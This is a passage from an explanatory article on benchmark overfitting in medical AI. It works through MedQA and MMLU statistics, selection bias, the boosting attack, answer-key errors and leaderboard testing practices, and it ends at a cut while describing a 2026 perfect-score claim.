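# Benchmark overfitting through repeated evaluation: USMLE questions, MMLU and medical AI scores

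## What medical exam benchmarks measure and how a score can mislead

A medical exam benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions, with an answer key and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Two sets of questions dominate medical exam testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One is MedQA, which has about 12,700 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the other is the group of medical subjects in MMLU, a broader benchmark that also covers law, history and elementary mathematics. Sayed and Schuldt (2025) tabulated the contents of four medical leaderboards (public rankings of models) in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* and found both sets in three of them.

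Benchmark overfitting occurs when models score higher on a fixed set of questions than they would on new questions of the same kind. This can happen without cheating. If a team tests forty versions of a model on the same questions and publishes the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winning version was partly lucky with those questions. Developers of medical AI have compared, tuned and chosen models on the same few public sets for years, which is a reason to question how far the scores can be trusted.

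### Training, development and test questions

Nearly every benchmark rests on the holdout method, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls "one simple trick". The data is split into a training set, which developers can use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank the models. TIMIT, a speech dataset whose first prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had this split. According to the textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (2021), this kind of testing led researchers who had at first objected to two evaluations a year to evaluate themselves every hour.

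Most benchmarks also have a third portion, the development set (or validation set), which developers use to make many small decisions, such as how to word the prompt, how many worked examples to include, or which saved version of a model to keep. They then use the test set to measure how good the chosen version is. MMLU makes these roles explicit. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) sets aside five questions per subject as worked examples for prompts, 1,540 questions for choosing settings, and 14,079 for measuring final accuracy.

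There is a statistical reason to keep the test questions back until the end. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a model would answer a share *p* of that population correctly, it has probability *p* of getting any one sampled question right, so the expected value of its average over the whole sample is also *p*. The test score may be high or low by luck, but it is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average.

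That argument holds only if the model is fixed before anyone sees its score on these questions. Suppose two versions of a model both have a true accuracy of 90%, but one happens to score 90.6% on the test set and the other 89.4%. The developer keeps the better scorer and reports 90.6%. If the scores had been reversed, the developer would have kept the other version and still reported 90.6%. The reported score is too high either way, even though neither version has trained on any test questions. On new questions, the chosen version would score about 90%.

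### MedQA

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled MedQA from medical exam questions in three languages. The name usually refers to the English part, which has 12,723 questions. The team scraped these from three exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio), removed duplicates and randomly split the rest into 10,178 training questions, 1,272 development questions and 1,273 test questions. To stay within fair use, they also deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options. The questions are in a public online repository, and the test answers are also public.

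A typical MedQA question describes one patient's case at length. The MedQA team sampled 100 questions from the development set, and 98 were patient cases while two asked for a single fact. In one of the team's examples, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancún. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood, and a urine culture is negative. The most likely cause, and the correct answer, is *Chlamydia trachomatis*; the other options are systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*.

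In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the test questions right, where guessing gets 25%. By October 2026, the top system in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) had reached 96.86%, or 1,233 of the 1,273 questions. There may not be much room left for improvement. The same team flagged 108 test questions that possibly depend on a picture or other visual material missing from the text, though they did not check whether a reader would need it.

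### The medical subjects of MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them by hand from free online sources. Many papers on medical AI report only a medical subset. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that introduced Med-PaLM, used six subjects: anatomy (135 test questions), clinical knowledge (265), college medicine (173), medical genetics (100), professional medicine (272) and college biology (144). Together they have 1,089 test questions, fewer than MedQA has.

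Many of these questions are short and test recall. One anatomy question asks which organ controls body temperature, sleep and appetite, and offers the adrenal glands, the hypothalamus (the correct answer), the pancreas and the thalamus. Others are only loosely medical. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), a paper on a language model with extra medical training, reprints a college medicine question about the main factors behind success in sport. The answer given is innate ability and the capacity to respond to training. The exception is professional medicine, whose questions come from practice material for the US licensing exam and read much like those in MedQA. High scores on that subject and on MedQA are therefore less independent than they may appear.

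### What a "USMLE score" usually is

Doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the United States. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners jointly sponsor the exam, which has three parts, called steps. *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, a comparison of two ChatGPT versions on exam-style questions, describes Step 1 as a test of the basic sciences behind medicine, Step 2 as a test of clinical knowledge, and Step 3 as a test of both biomedical and clinical science. Step 3 also includes simulated cases that the candidate manages on a computer. The live questions are secret, but the programme publishes a free set of sample questions with answer keys.

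In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, one of the best-known studies in the field, Kung and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from a public release of 376 sample items, after screening for those with images. The American Medical Association covered the study under the headline *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*, but ChatGPT had not sat the exam. Within days, in a statement of 10 February, the exam's organisers (USMLE, 2023) pointed out that the study had used published practice questions, and that such studies leave out the computer simulations and any questions with pictures or heart sounds. They also noted that MedQA consists of test-preparation material from an unaffiliated third party. They saw insufficient evidence that AI could pass the exam, but expected that models might well improve dramatically.

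The loose usage has continued despite the correction. Singhal and colleagues call MedQA "US Medical License Exam questions" in their abstract, and *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) still describes it as drawn from the exam. This description has some support, since Jin and colleagues write that their pool mixes real and mock exams. But the websites they list for the US questions are the three preparation sites, so it is safer to read a "USMLE score" as a score on practice questions unless the paper shows otherwise.

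This matters for overfitting as well as labelling. Fresh questions "from the same source" as MedQA would be new practice questions from sites like those three. A model might do worse on the real exam simply because that exam is different.

### How much luck is in a score

Even a model that nobody selected will not score exactly its true accuracy. The usual measure of the wobble is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy when luck in the draw of questions is the only thing at work. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives the formula

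$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. (In practice the observed score stands in for the unknown *p*.) At 90% accuracy the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Divide by 1,273 questions, take the square root, and the result is 0.0084, or 0.84 percentage points. With 100 questions it is 0.03, or 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 90% on MedQA is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 88.4% to 91.6%. On medical genetics the same 90% could mean anything from 84% to 96%.

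| Test set | Questions | Standard error at 90% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, six medical subjects together | 1,089 | 0.91 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1.8 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 1.8 |
| College medicine | 173 | 2.3 |
| College biology | 144 | 2.5 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 2.6 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 3.0 |

The formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently. Miller found that the correct standard error could be more than three times what the formula gives when several questions share one passage of text. Most MedQA questions describe different patients, so the formula is probably a decent approximation for them.

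Two models tested on the same questions tend to miss the same ones, so some of the chance variation cancels out when their scores are compared. If each has an accuracy of 90% on MedQA and their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.84 points, the same as for a single score. Chance alone could therefore easily give one of two equally good models a lead of one point, or about 13 questions.

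Chance of this sort pushes scores up as often as down. Overfitting pushes them up. It has a simple definition:

*benchmark overfitting = reported score − expected accuracy on new questions from the same source*

A model that reports 93% and would average 91% on new questions of the same kind has overfitted by two points. For one model, fixed in advance and scored once, the difference averages out to zero. When a developer picks the best of several scores, chance can inflate the result, and the standard error limits by how much. The standard error for a 100-question subject is about three and a half times that for MedQA.

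### Four ways a score can exceed a model's usefulness

A multiple-choice score records which option the model picked, but not how it chose that option. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can earn the same mark by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data. A gap between a high score and real usefulness can therefore have different causes, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

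Repeated testing most directly makes scores misleading through selection. Someone scores several models, or several versions of one, on the same test set and uses the scores to decide which to keep. The winner's score then overstates its true accuracy by an amount called the selection bias, or winner's curse. Adaptive overfitting is a slower form of this, in which developers use earlier scores to design each new version and the models gradually come to fit the quirks of one test set. Even careful work is not entirely free of the problem. Freyer and colleagues followed the holdout method, using only development questions to build their testing software and keeping the test questions for scoring. But they scored 28 model configurations on those 1,273 test questions, and the 96.86% is the highest of the 28 scores.

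Contamination means the model's training data included test questions or their answers, verbatim or paraphrased. This can happen unintentionally when the answer key is public. Contamination can inflate a model's score the first time it is tested.

A developer can also train a model for the test task, using a large amount of exam-style material that isn't from the test set. MedQA includes 10,178 training questions for this purpose. This training should also raise accuracy on new exam questions, so it need not involve overfitting as defined above. The score misleads readers who treat it as a measure of general medical skill, or who compare it with the score of a model that didn't have this training.

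Finally, exam questions differ from clinical work. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. A model's reported accuracy on exam questions may be correct and still be a poor guide to its work with patients, where it has no list of four answers to choose from. Freyer and colleagues say they chose MedQA for a controlled comparison, not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

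Of these, only selection is caused by repeated evaluation. The other three could mislead just as badly about a model tested only once, so limiting how often developers may use a test set would not prevent them. Testing on new questions from the same source would reveal the combined effect of selection and contamination, but not which was responsible, and it would not detect the other two. The following sections cover how much each of the four contributes to medical scores, beginning with selection.

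## The case that repeated testing inflates scores: the statistics of picking the best

The best of many scores tends to overstate the winner's true accuracy, by an amount that depends on how the developer uses the scores. The error grows very slowly with the number of models if the developer only uses the scores to pick a winner from a list drawn up beforehand, but it can grow much faster if earlier scores also influence what the developer builds next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They consider picking from a known, fixed list easy to correct for, but the usual corrections fail once the choice of models depends on earlier results.

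### The best of many equal models

Take *k* models that all have a true accuracy of 90% on questions like those in MedQA, and suppose for now that their chance errors are unrelated. Each score is then 90% plus or minus some luck. On a test this long the luck closely follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) whose standard deviation is the standard error, 0.84 points. The best score is 90% plus the largest of *k* draws from that curve. On average the largest of ten draws is 1.54 standard errors above the middle. For a hundred draws the figure is 2.51, and for a thousand it is 3.24. If *m<sub>k</sub>* stands for this number, the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by

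$$\text{selection bias} \approx m_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 models on MedQA, the expected inflation is 2.51 × 0.84, or about 2.1 points, so the developer would typically report 92.1% for a model that gets 90% of new questions right.

| Equally good models scored | Average largest draw (standard errors) | Bias on MedQA, 1,273 questions (points) | Bias on a 100-question subject (points) |
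|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.7 | 9.7 |

The last column is a little too high, because the bell curve fits poorly with only 100 questions and a maximum score of 100%. An exact calculation for 100 models gives 6.7 points instead of 7.5, which would still make a 90% model appear to get nearly 97% on medical genetics.

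Ordinary error bars don't correct for picking the best score. A 95% confidence interval around the typical winning score of 92.1% on MedQA runs from about 90.6% to 93.6%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%. The interval is valid only for a model chosen without looking at its score, and this model was chosen because it scored highest.

Once many models have been tested, testing more adds little bias. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.6 points on MedQA. The number of questions matters more, since the bias is inversely proportional to its square root. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this relationship for leaderboards on which several models are truly tied for first, and calculate that halving the bias takes about four times as many questions. They also point out that private benchmarks have the same bias, because it comes from chance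 in the sample of questions and not from anyone having seen them.

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on 14 existing benchmarks, mostly of coding, customer service and general chat, and none of them medical. They estimated that the leader's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than a point on seven of the 14. The largest estimate was for a 50-task test of following instructions, with 81 models. They also measured the effect more directly by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, picking the leader on one half and rescoring it on the other. The average gap between the two scores was 2.38 points. Scores on half a benchmark are noisier, so the square-root rule suggests a gap nearer 1.7 points on a full one.

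### Models that differ, and models that err alike

The formula is close to a worst case for one-off selection because it treats all the models as equally good. Real candidates differ, so a high score partly reflects real ability. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.84 points, the same as the chance errors. The winner on MedQA will score about 3 points above the average model, with half of that lead due to higher true accuracy and the other 1.5 points due to luck. Picking the best scorer is still sensible here, but its score should be adjusted downward.

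Two of the benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' study illustrate how much this can matter. Both have 114 customer-service tasks and the same number of competing models, seven. On the retail tasks five models were too close to separate, and the estimated bias was 2.2 points. On the telecom tasks one model was clearly ahead, with a score of 98%, and the bias was under 0.2 points. (Scores near 100% also vary less by chance, which accounts for some of the difference.)

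The formula also treats the models' errors as unrelated, which is plainly false for forty versions of one model trained on much the same data. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, handle this by splitting each score's luck into a shared part and a part of its own. In a simplified form, the score of version *i* is

$$\text{score}_i = p + SE\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

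where *Z* and *ε<sub>i</sub>* are independent draws from the standard bell curve and *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of any two versions. All the versions have the same *Z*. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit this family of models, *Z* is high and every version does well, but the developer cannot exploit that by choosing among them. Only the *ε<sub>i</sub>* differ from one version to the next. Selection therefore picks the largest *ε<sub>i</sub>*, and the bias becomes

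$$m_k \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

This is the same as the earlier formula when the correlation is 0. If the correlation is 1, the versions are effectively copies of each other, and testing more of them has no effect. A correlation of 0.71 gives a factor of √0.29, or 0.54, which cuts the inflation for 100 models on MedQA from 2.1 points to about 1.1. That is about as much as seven unrelated models would inflate the best score.

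The 0.71 is only an illustration. It is the median that Yang and Chen found for 12 families of related models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averages six general benchmarks. Versions of a medical model might resemble each other more or less than that on MedQA, depending on what the developer varied.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) had earlier argued, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, that similarity between models helps explain why image-recognition test sets remained reliable despite heavy use. Similarity seems to be the main reason to expect less inflation than the simple formula gives, but it doesn't remove the inflation. Yang and Chen mention one documented case of private selection, in which Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform that ranks chatbots in head-to-head contests, and released the best. On MedQA, picking the best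 of 27 equally good variants would add 1.7 points if their errors were unrelated, and 0.9 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.71.

### When earlier scores shape later models

So far the developer has drawn up the list of models before seeing any scores. For such a list there is a simple guarantee, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point. The chance that one model's score misses its true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2e<sup>−2*ε*²*n*</sup>. With *k* models, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most *k* times as large:

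$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives *ε* = √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)). For a test with 1,273 questions, the margin is 3.8 points for one model, 5.7 points for 100 and 7.1 points for 10,000. These margins are wide because they hold whatever the models' true accuracy is. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so the margin grows slowly, like √(log *k*/*n*). Mania and colleagues calculated that more than 250,000 models of typical accuracy could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with a 95% chance that every score would be within one point of the model's true accuracy. MedQA has too few questions to provide the same guarantee for even one model with 90% accuracy.

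Developers rarely work from a fixed list of candidates. They score a model, change the prompt or the training data in response, and score it again. Hardt (2015) explained in *The reusable holdout*, a blog post for Google, that the new model then depends on the test set, so the holdout method is no longer valid for it. Adaptive overfitting can therefore occur even if the team never looks at the questions.

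The guarantee gets so much weaker because the number of possible models grows so fast. A score on 1,273 questions can take 1,274 different values. A developer whose second model depends on the first score could build any of 1,274 second models, and then any of 1,274 × 1,274 third models. By the eleventh model there are about 10<sup>31</sup> possibilities. The developer will build only one of them, but which one depends on the test set, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover them all. Mania and colleagues note that there are up to (*n* + 1)<sup>*k*−1</sup> possibilities after *k* rounds. Replacing log *k* with the logarithm of that number, (*k* − 1) log(*n* + 1), gives an error of about √(*k* log *n*/*n*). More refined arguments remove the log *n* and leave √(*k*/*n*).

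The difference is large for a heavily used test set. If the number of evaluations rises from 100 to 10,000, √(log *k*) grows by a factor of 1.4 and √*k* by a factor of 10. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) expresses the same difference as the number of test questions needed to keep every score within a given margin of error. That number has to grow with the logarithm of the number of evaluations if the developer planned them all in advance, but in direct proportion to the number of evaluations if the developer sees exact scores and can adapt to them.

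### Coin flips that score 59%

Blum and Hardt described a procedure that produces errors as large as the √(*k*/*n*) limit allows, which shows that the limit is not just a result of overly cautious counting. The procedure, which they called the boosting attack, requires no knowledge of the subject and no access to the questions.

A hypothetical test has 1,273 yes/no questions, the same number of questions as MedQA. Half the answers are yes, in no particular pattern. An attacker sees the score of each submission but never the answer key.

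1. The attacker fills in 100 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every question. Each sheet has a true accuracy of 50%.
2. The attacker submits all 100 and notes the scores. By luck, they fall an average of 1.1 points above or below 50%, which is about 14 questions.
3. On every sheet that scored below 50%, the attacker changes each yes to no and each no to yes. A sheet with 48.6% now has 51.4%. All 100 sheets are now at 50% or better, with an average of 51.1%.
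4. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of the 100 sheets give, and submits the result as one final sheet.

The final sheet gets about 59% of the questions right, because that is the chance that the correct answer wins the majority vote on any one question. Each of the 100 sheets has a 51.1% chance of being right, so the expected number of correct votes is 51.1, with a standard deviation of 5. Luck gives each sheet only a tiny advantage, but the advantages all favour the same correct answers, while the mistakes are scattered and largely cancel out. On new questions the procedure is still coin flipping, and its true accuracy is 50%.

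Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 56% here. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) use those sheets too, and give more weight to sheets whose scores are further from half. In their example, 100 sheets of guesses on 1,000 items produce a score about 10 points too high.

The same 100 scores would do much less damage if the attacker just kept the best sheet:

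| Coin-flip sheets scored | Score of the best single sheet | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.2% | 52.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 53.5% | 59% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 54.5% | 76% | 50% |

For moderate numbers of sheets, the vote's excess is roughly √(*k*/*n*) divided by π, so using four times as many sheets doubles it but barely improves the best single sheet's score. Only the last step of the attack is adaptive, since the attacker could have written all the coin-flip sheets in advance and needs to look at their scores only once before combining them.

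Blum and Hardt tested the attack in a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score improved steadily as the number of submissions grew, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle did at the time, made no difference. The attack still works when the scores are off by up to about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels used for scoring. That is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels and 2.8 for 1,273, the size of MedQA's test set. Rounding to whole percentages changes a score by at most half a point, so it would not prevent the attack on a test of MedQA's size.

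The principle applies beyond exams. In their paper on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst with many measurements that are all pure noise. The analyst checks whether each one averages slightly above or below zero in the sample, reverses the sign of those with negative averages and adds everything up. With 100 measurements, the combined signal looks ten times as strong as a typical single one, although the true signal is zero.

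### Four options and a model that knows some medicine

The attack is harder on MedQA, which has four options per question, than on a test with two. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of submissions needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of options. Four options should therefore require at least about twice as many submissions as two. With four options, a random answer sheet is right less often, and learning that an answer is wrong no longer reveals the right one.

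A real developer, though, starts with a model that does better than chance. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the questions still in doubt and the options still plausible for each. Suppose a model answers 1,019 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly and with certainty. On the other 254 it has narrowed the choice to two options, one of them correct, and it picks the right one half the time. Its true accuracy is 90%. A developer who knew which questions were in doubt could run the yes/no attack on those 254 alone. After 100 submissions the vote would get about 69% of them right instead of 50%, a gain of about 49 questions, and the reported score would be 93.8%. Keeping the best of the 100 submissions instead would give 91.6%. These assumptions favor the attacker, because real models are sometimes confidently wrong and the right answer is not always among their top two.

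Feldman and colleagues tried this kind of attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, starting from a standard model with about 75% accuracy. In their best version, they used only the model's top two labels for each image. This raised the score by about 3 points, but needed 5,000 submissions.

The attack proves that a reused test set can fail badly, and that the error can't be guaranteed to stay within √(log *k*/*n*) if developers see exact scores and can use them however they like. It isn't evidence that developers of medical AI behave this way. Anyone who wanted to cheat on MedQA could simply use the public answer key. A more realistic worry is that someone might do a mild version of the attack in good faith. Mania and colleagues compare it to selective ensembling, where a developer keeps the models that scored well and combines their predictions. A team that kept the ten prompts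 that scored best on the test set and combined their answers by majority vote would be doing much the same thing. The damage would probably be far smaller, because the ten sets of answers would agree on most questions and few results would depend on luck. Feldman and colleagues also doubt that a well-intentioned practitioner would stumble on the more elaborate attacks needed for tests with many answer options.

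Early readings of the data conflict on how much overfitting occurs in ordinary use. Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle's contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Participants in these contests get repeated feedback from one test set and a final score from another. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to one contest and found little overfitting, with the differences between the two scores mostly within the range of chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) later compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

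## Where selection enters medical AI results

A medical AI developer makes dozens of choices between the raw model and the published score, and can settle any of them by comparing scores and keeping the better option. The team chooses the mixture of training texts, the saved version of the model (the checkpoint), the prompt and the worked examples. If the system samples several answers to each question and takes the most common one, the team also chooses how many to sample. If it looks things up, they choose how many searches it runs. The team then decides which results to publish, and other teams decide which published methods to copy.

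Teams should make these choices on development questions, but readers can seldom check whether they did. Because MedQA's answer key is public, a team can score forty checkpoints on the test questions without anyone else knowing.

Selection is hardest to avoid when a team copies methods from earlier work. The team may never use the test questions while building its system and still start from methods that became popular because they scored well on those same questions. For instance, majority voting over sampled answers appears in Google's Med-PaLM paper of 2022 and again in its Med-Gemini system of 2024. Voting also helps on many other tests, so copying it probably does little harm.

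### MedQA scores from 2022 to 2026

In late 2022 the best published score on MedQA was about 50%. Singhal and colleagues' Med-PaLM paper raised it to 67.6% that December. By mid-2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 had reached 86.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4 86.1%, according to the model comparison in *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024). The next two records came from more elaborate ways of using a model. Medprompt, a prompting method whose designers held back some questions as a check, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) then reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini.

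| Year | System | MedQA score | What the developers or testers adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General Google model in the Med-PaLM paper | 67.6% | Worked examples; majority vote over sampled answers |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | Further training, including on MedQA; highest of several reported versions |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% | Five worked examples in the prompt |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% | A specialised prompting method |
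| 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% | Repeated training on the model's own explanations of MedQA training questions; four rounds of web search |
| 2026 | o1, tested by Vals AI | 96.5% | No medical tuning; a fixed answer format |

Med-Gemini has many settings of this kind. For each question, the model writes several lines of reasoning. If their answers disagree by more than a set threshold, it writes three search queries, reads the results and tries again. Saab and colleagues allowed four rounds of this on MedQA but one on their other two text benchmarks. Accuracy on MedQA rose with each round, from 87.2% to 91.1%. If the team chose the number of rounds by looking at test scores, most of the 3.9-point gain would still be real, because picking the best of five equally good versions would add only about 0.9 points, even if their errors were unrelated.

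The latest scores come from general-purpose models. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a now-archived leaderboard of 95 entries, ranks OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, GPT 5.1 second with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro third with 96.37%. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA. The official test set has only 1,273, so the sample must include training or development questions, and the scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. The first nine entries are within half a point of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so their order is largely due to chance.

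Cohere's Command R+ is last in the same ranking with 2.65%, far below what random guessing would score. Vals AI explains that the model had trouble writing its answers in the required format and sometimes left out the letter of the option. Cohere would have noticed this and reworded the prompt before publishing any results. Competitors running the model as a baseline would have less reason to fix the prompt.

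Selection can't explain much of the rise from 50% to 96.5%. On a test of this length, keeping the best of 100 equally good models adds about 3.5 points at 50% accuracy, and less at higher scores. The rest must have other causes, such as better medical knowledge, practice on exam-style material or earlier exposure to the questions. But selection could easily have determined which system held the record at a given time. Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4 by 0.4 points, or about five questions, and Med-Gemini led Medprompt by 0.9 points. Chance could account for either lead.

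### When only one model gets its best prompt

Much of the case for specialised medical models comes from developers who train a general model further on medical text and report a higher exam score. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that improvement remains when both models are evaluated with equal care. They compared each of seven medical language models with the general model it was built from, so the two differed only in the medical training. They used 13 question sets, including two versions of MedQA and nine MMLU subjects.

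For each model and question set, the team tried 11 prompt formats with 10 groups of three worked examples, making 110 combinations. They kept the combination that scored best on up to 500 validation questions, then ran the model once on the test questions. To decide whether a difference was more than chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and checked whether the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

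The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the other 49.8%. Only two of the seven medical models beat their general counterparts with any consistency, and one of these, OpenBioLLM-70B, lost its advantage when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison the way many developers do. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to the general model and counted any higher raw score as a win. Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. Part of that increase comes from counting every difference as a win, because raw scores are almost never equal and two equally good models would each win about half the time. But 70.5% is well above half, and a reader would take it as clear evidence that medical training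 works.

The team chose every prompt in this experiment using validation questions, so no test score is inflated by luck. The general model's score is too low because it received a prompt chosen for a different model, and a secret test set would not prevent that.

The results also depended on how the models had to answer. When Jeong and colleagues made every model choose an option letter instead of writing freely, the medical models' losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7% and ties rose to 74.1%. This suggests that many of the losses came from wrongly formatted answers rather than poorer medical knowledge.

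Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the study to ten medical language models and to questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. When the team also trained both models on each task's own questions, medical training did help, but the average gain on medical knowledge questions was only 1.6%. The team also checked how the developers of nine medical model families had made their original claims. Six had compared the new model with the general one it came from, two had partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none had tested for statistical significance. All the language models in these studies were open models of modest size by current standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

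### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

Meta tested its Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public website for general chat where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and identified the company behind each anonymous model. They traced 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

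Singh and colleagues used simulation to estimate the gain from testing several variants and choosing the top scorer, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 rating points from testing 10 variants, while their fuller description gives about 50 from testing 20. The gain is not all luck, because the simulated variants differed in true quality and the top scorer tended to be a better model. With a margin of error of about 20 points on each rating, luck alone would add roughly 20 points to the best of 20 equally good variants.

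They also tried it on the live site. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed that Cohere had entered models in the Arena.

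This shows that large companies test many variants when a public ranking matters and the rules allow it, but not that medical developers do the same on MedQA. Outsiders could count the Arena variants because each one had to answer the public's questions. They have no such record when a developer scores variants on a downloaded copy of MedQA.

### Errors in the answer key

Once scores pass 95%, mistakes in the benchmark matter as much as luck. Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians re-examine every question in the MedQA test set. The physicians answered each question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. Counting only unanimous verdicts from panels of three, 3.8% of questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. These add up to 7.4%,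 or about 94 of the 1,273 questions.

Leaving out questions with missing information or a wrong answer key raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%. A looser rule, which required only a majority of the panel to reject a question, removed up to 20.9% of the questions and raised accuracy to 92.9%. The small first increase implies that the model had matched the official answer on roughly four-fifths of the faulty questions.

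The same must be true of stronger systems. The top system in Freyer and colleagues' comparison missed 40 of the 1,273 questions. If the physicians were right about the 94, it agreed with the key on at least 54 questions that don't properly support one answer. It could have matched the key on many of these by guessing well from incomplete information. Agreement is more suspicious where the key is plainly wrong, because a model that had learned the answers in training would also give the wrong answer.

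Removing faulty questions is legitimate, because when the answer key is wrong, a model loses a mark for giving the right answer. Two models with scores near 97% may differ mainly in how often they agree with the key's mistakes. But it matters how the reviewers choose the questions to remove. In Saab and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed every question, whether or not Med-Gemini had answered it correctly.

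### A perfect score on 660 questions

In September 2026 the company OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, announced that its new model Darwin had answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% on the same questions, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. These percentages correspond to two, five and six errors.

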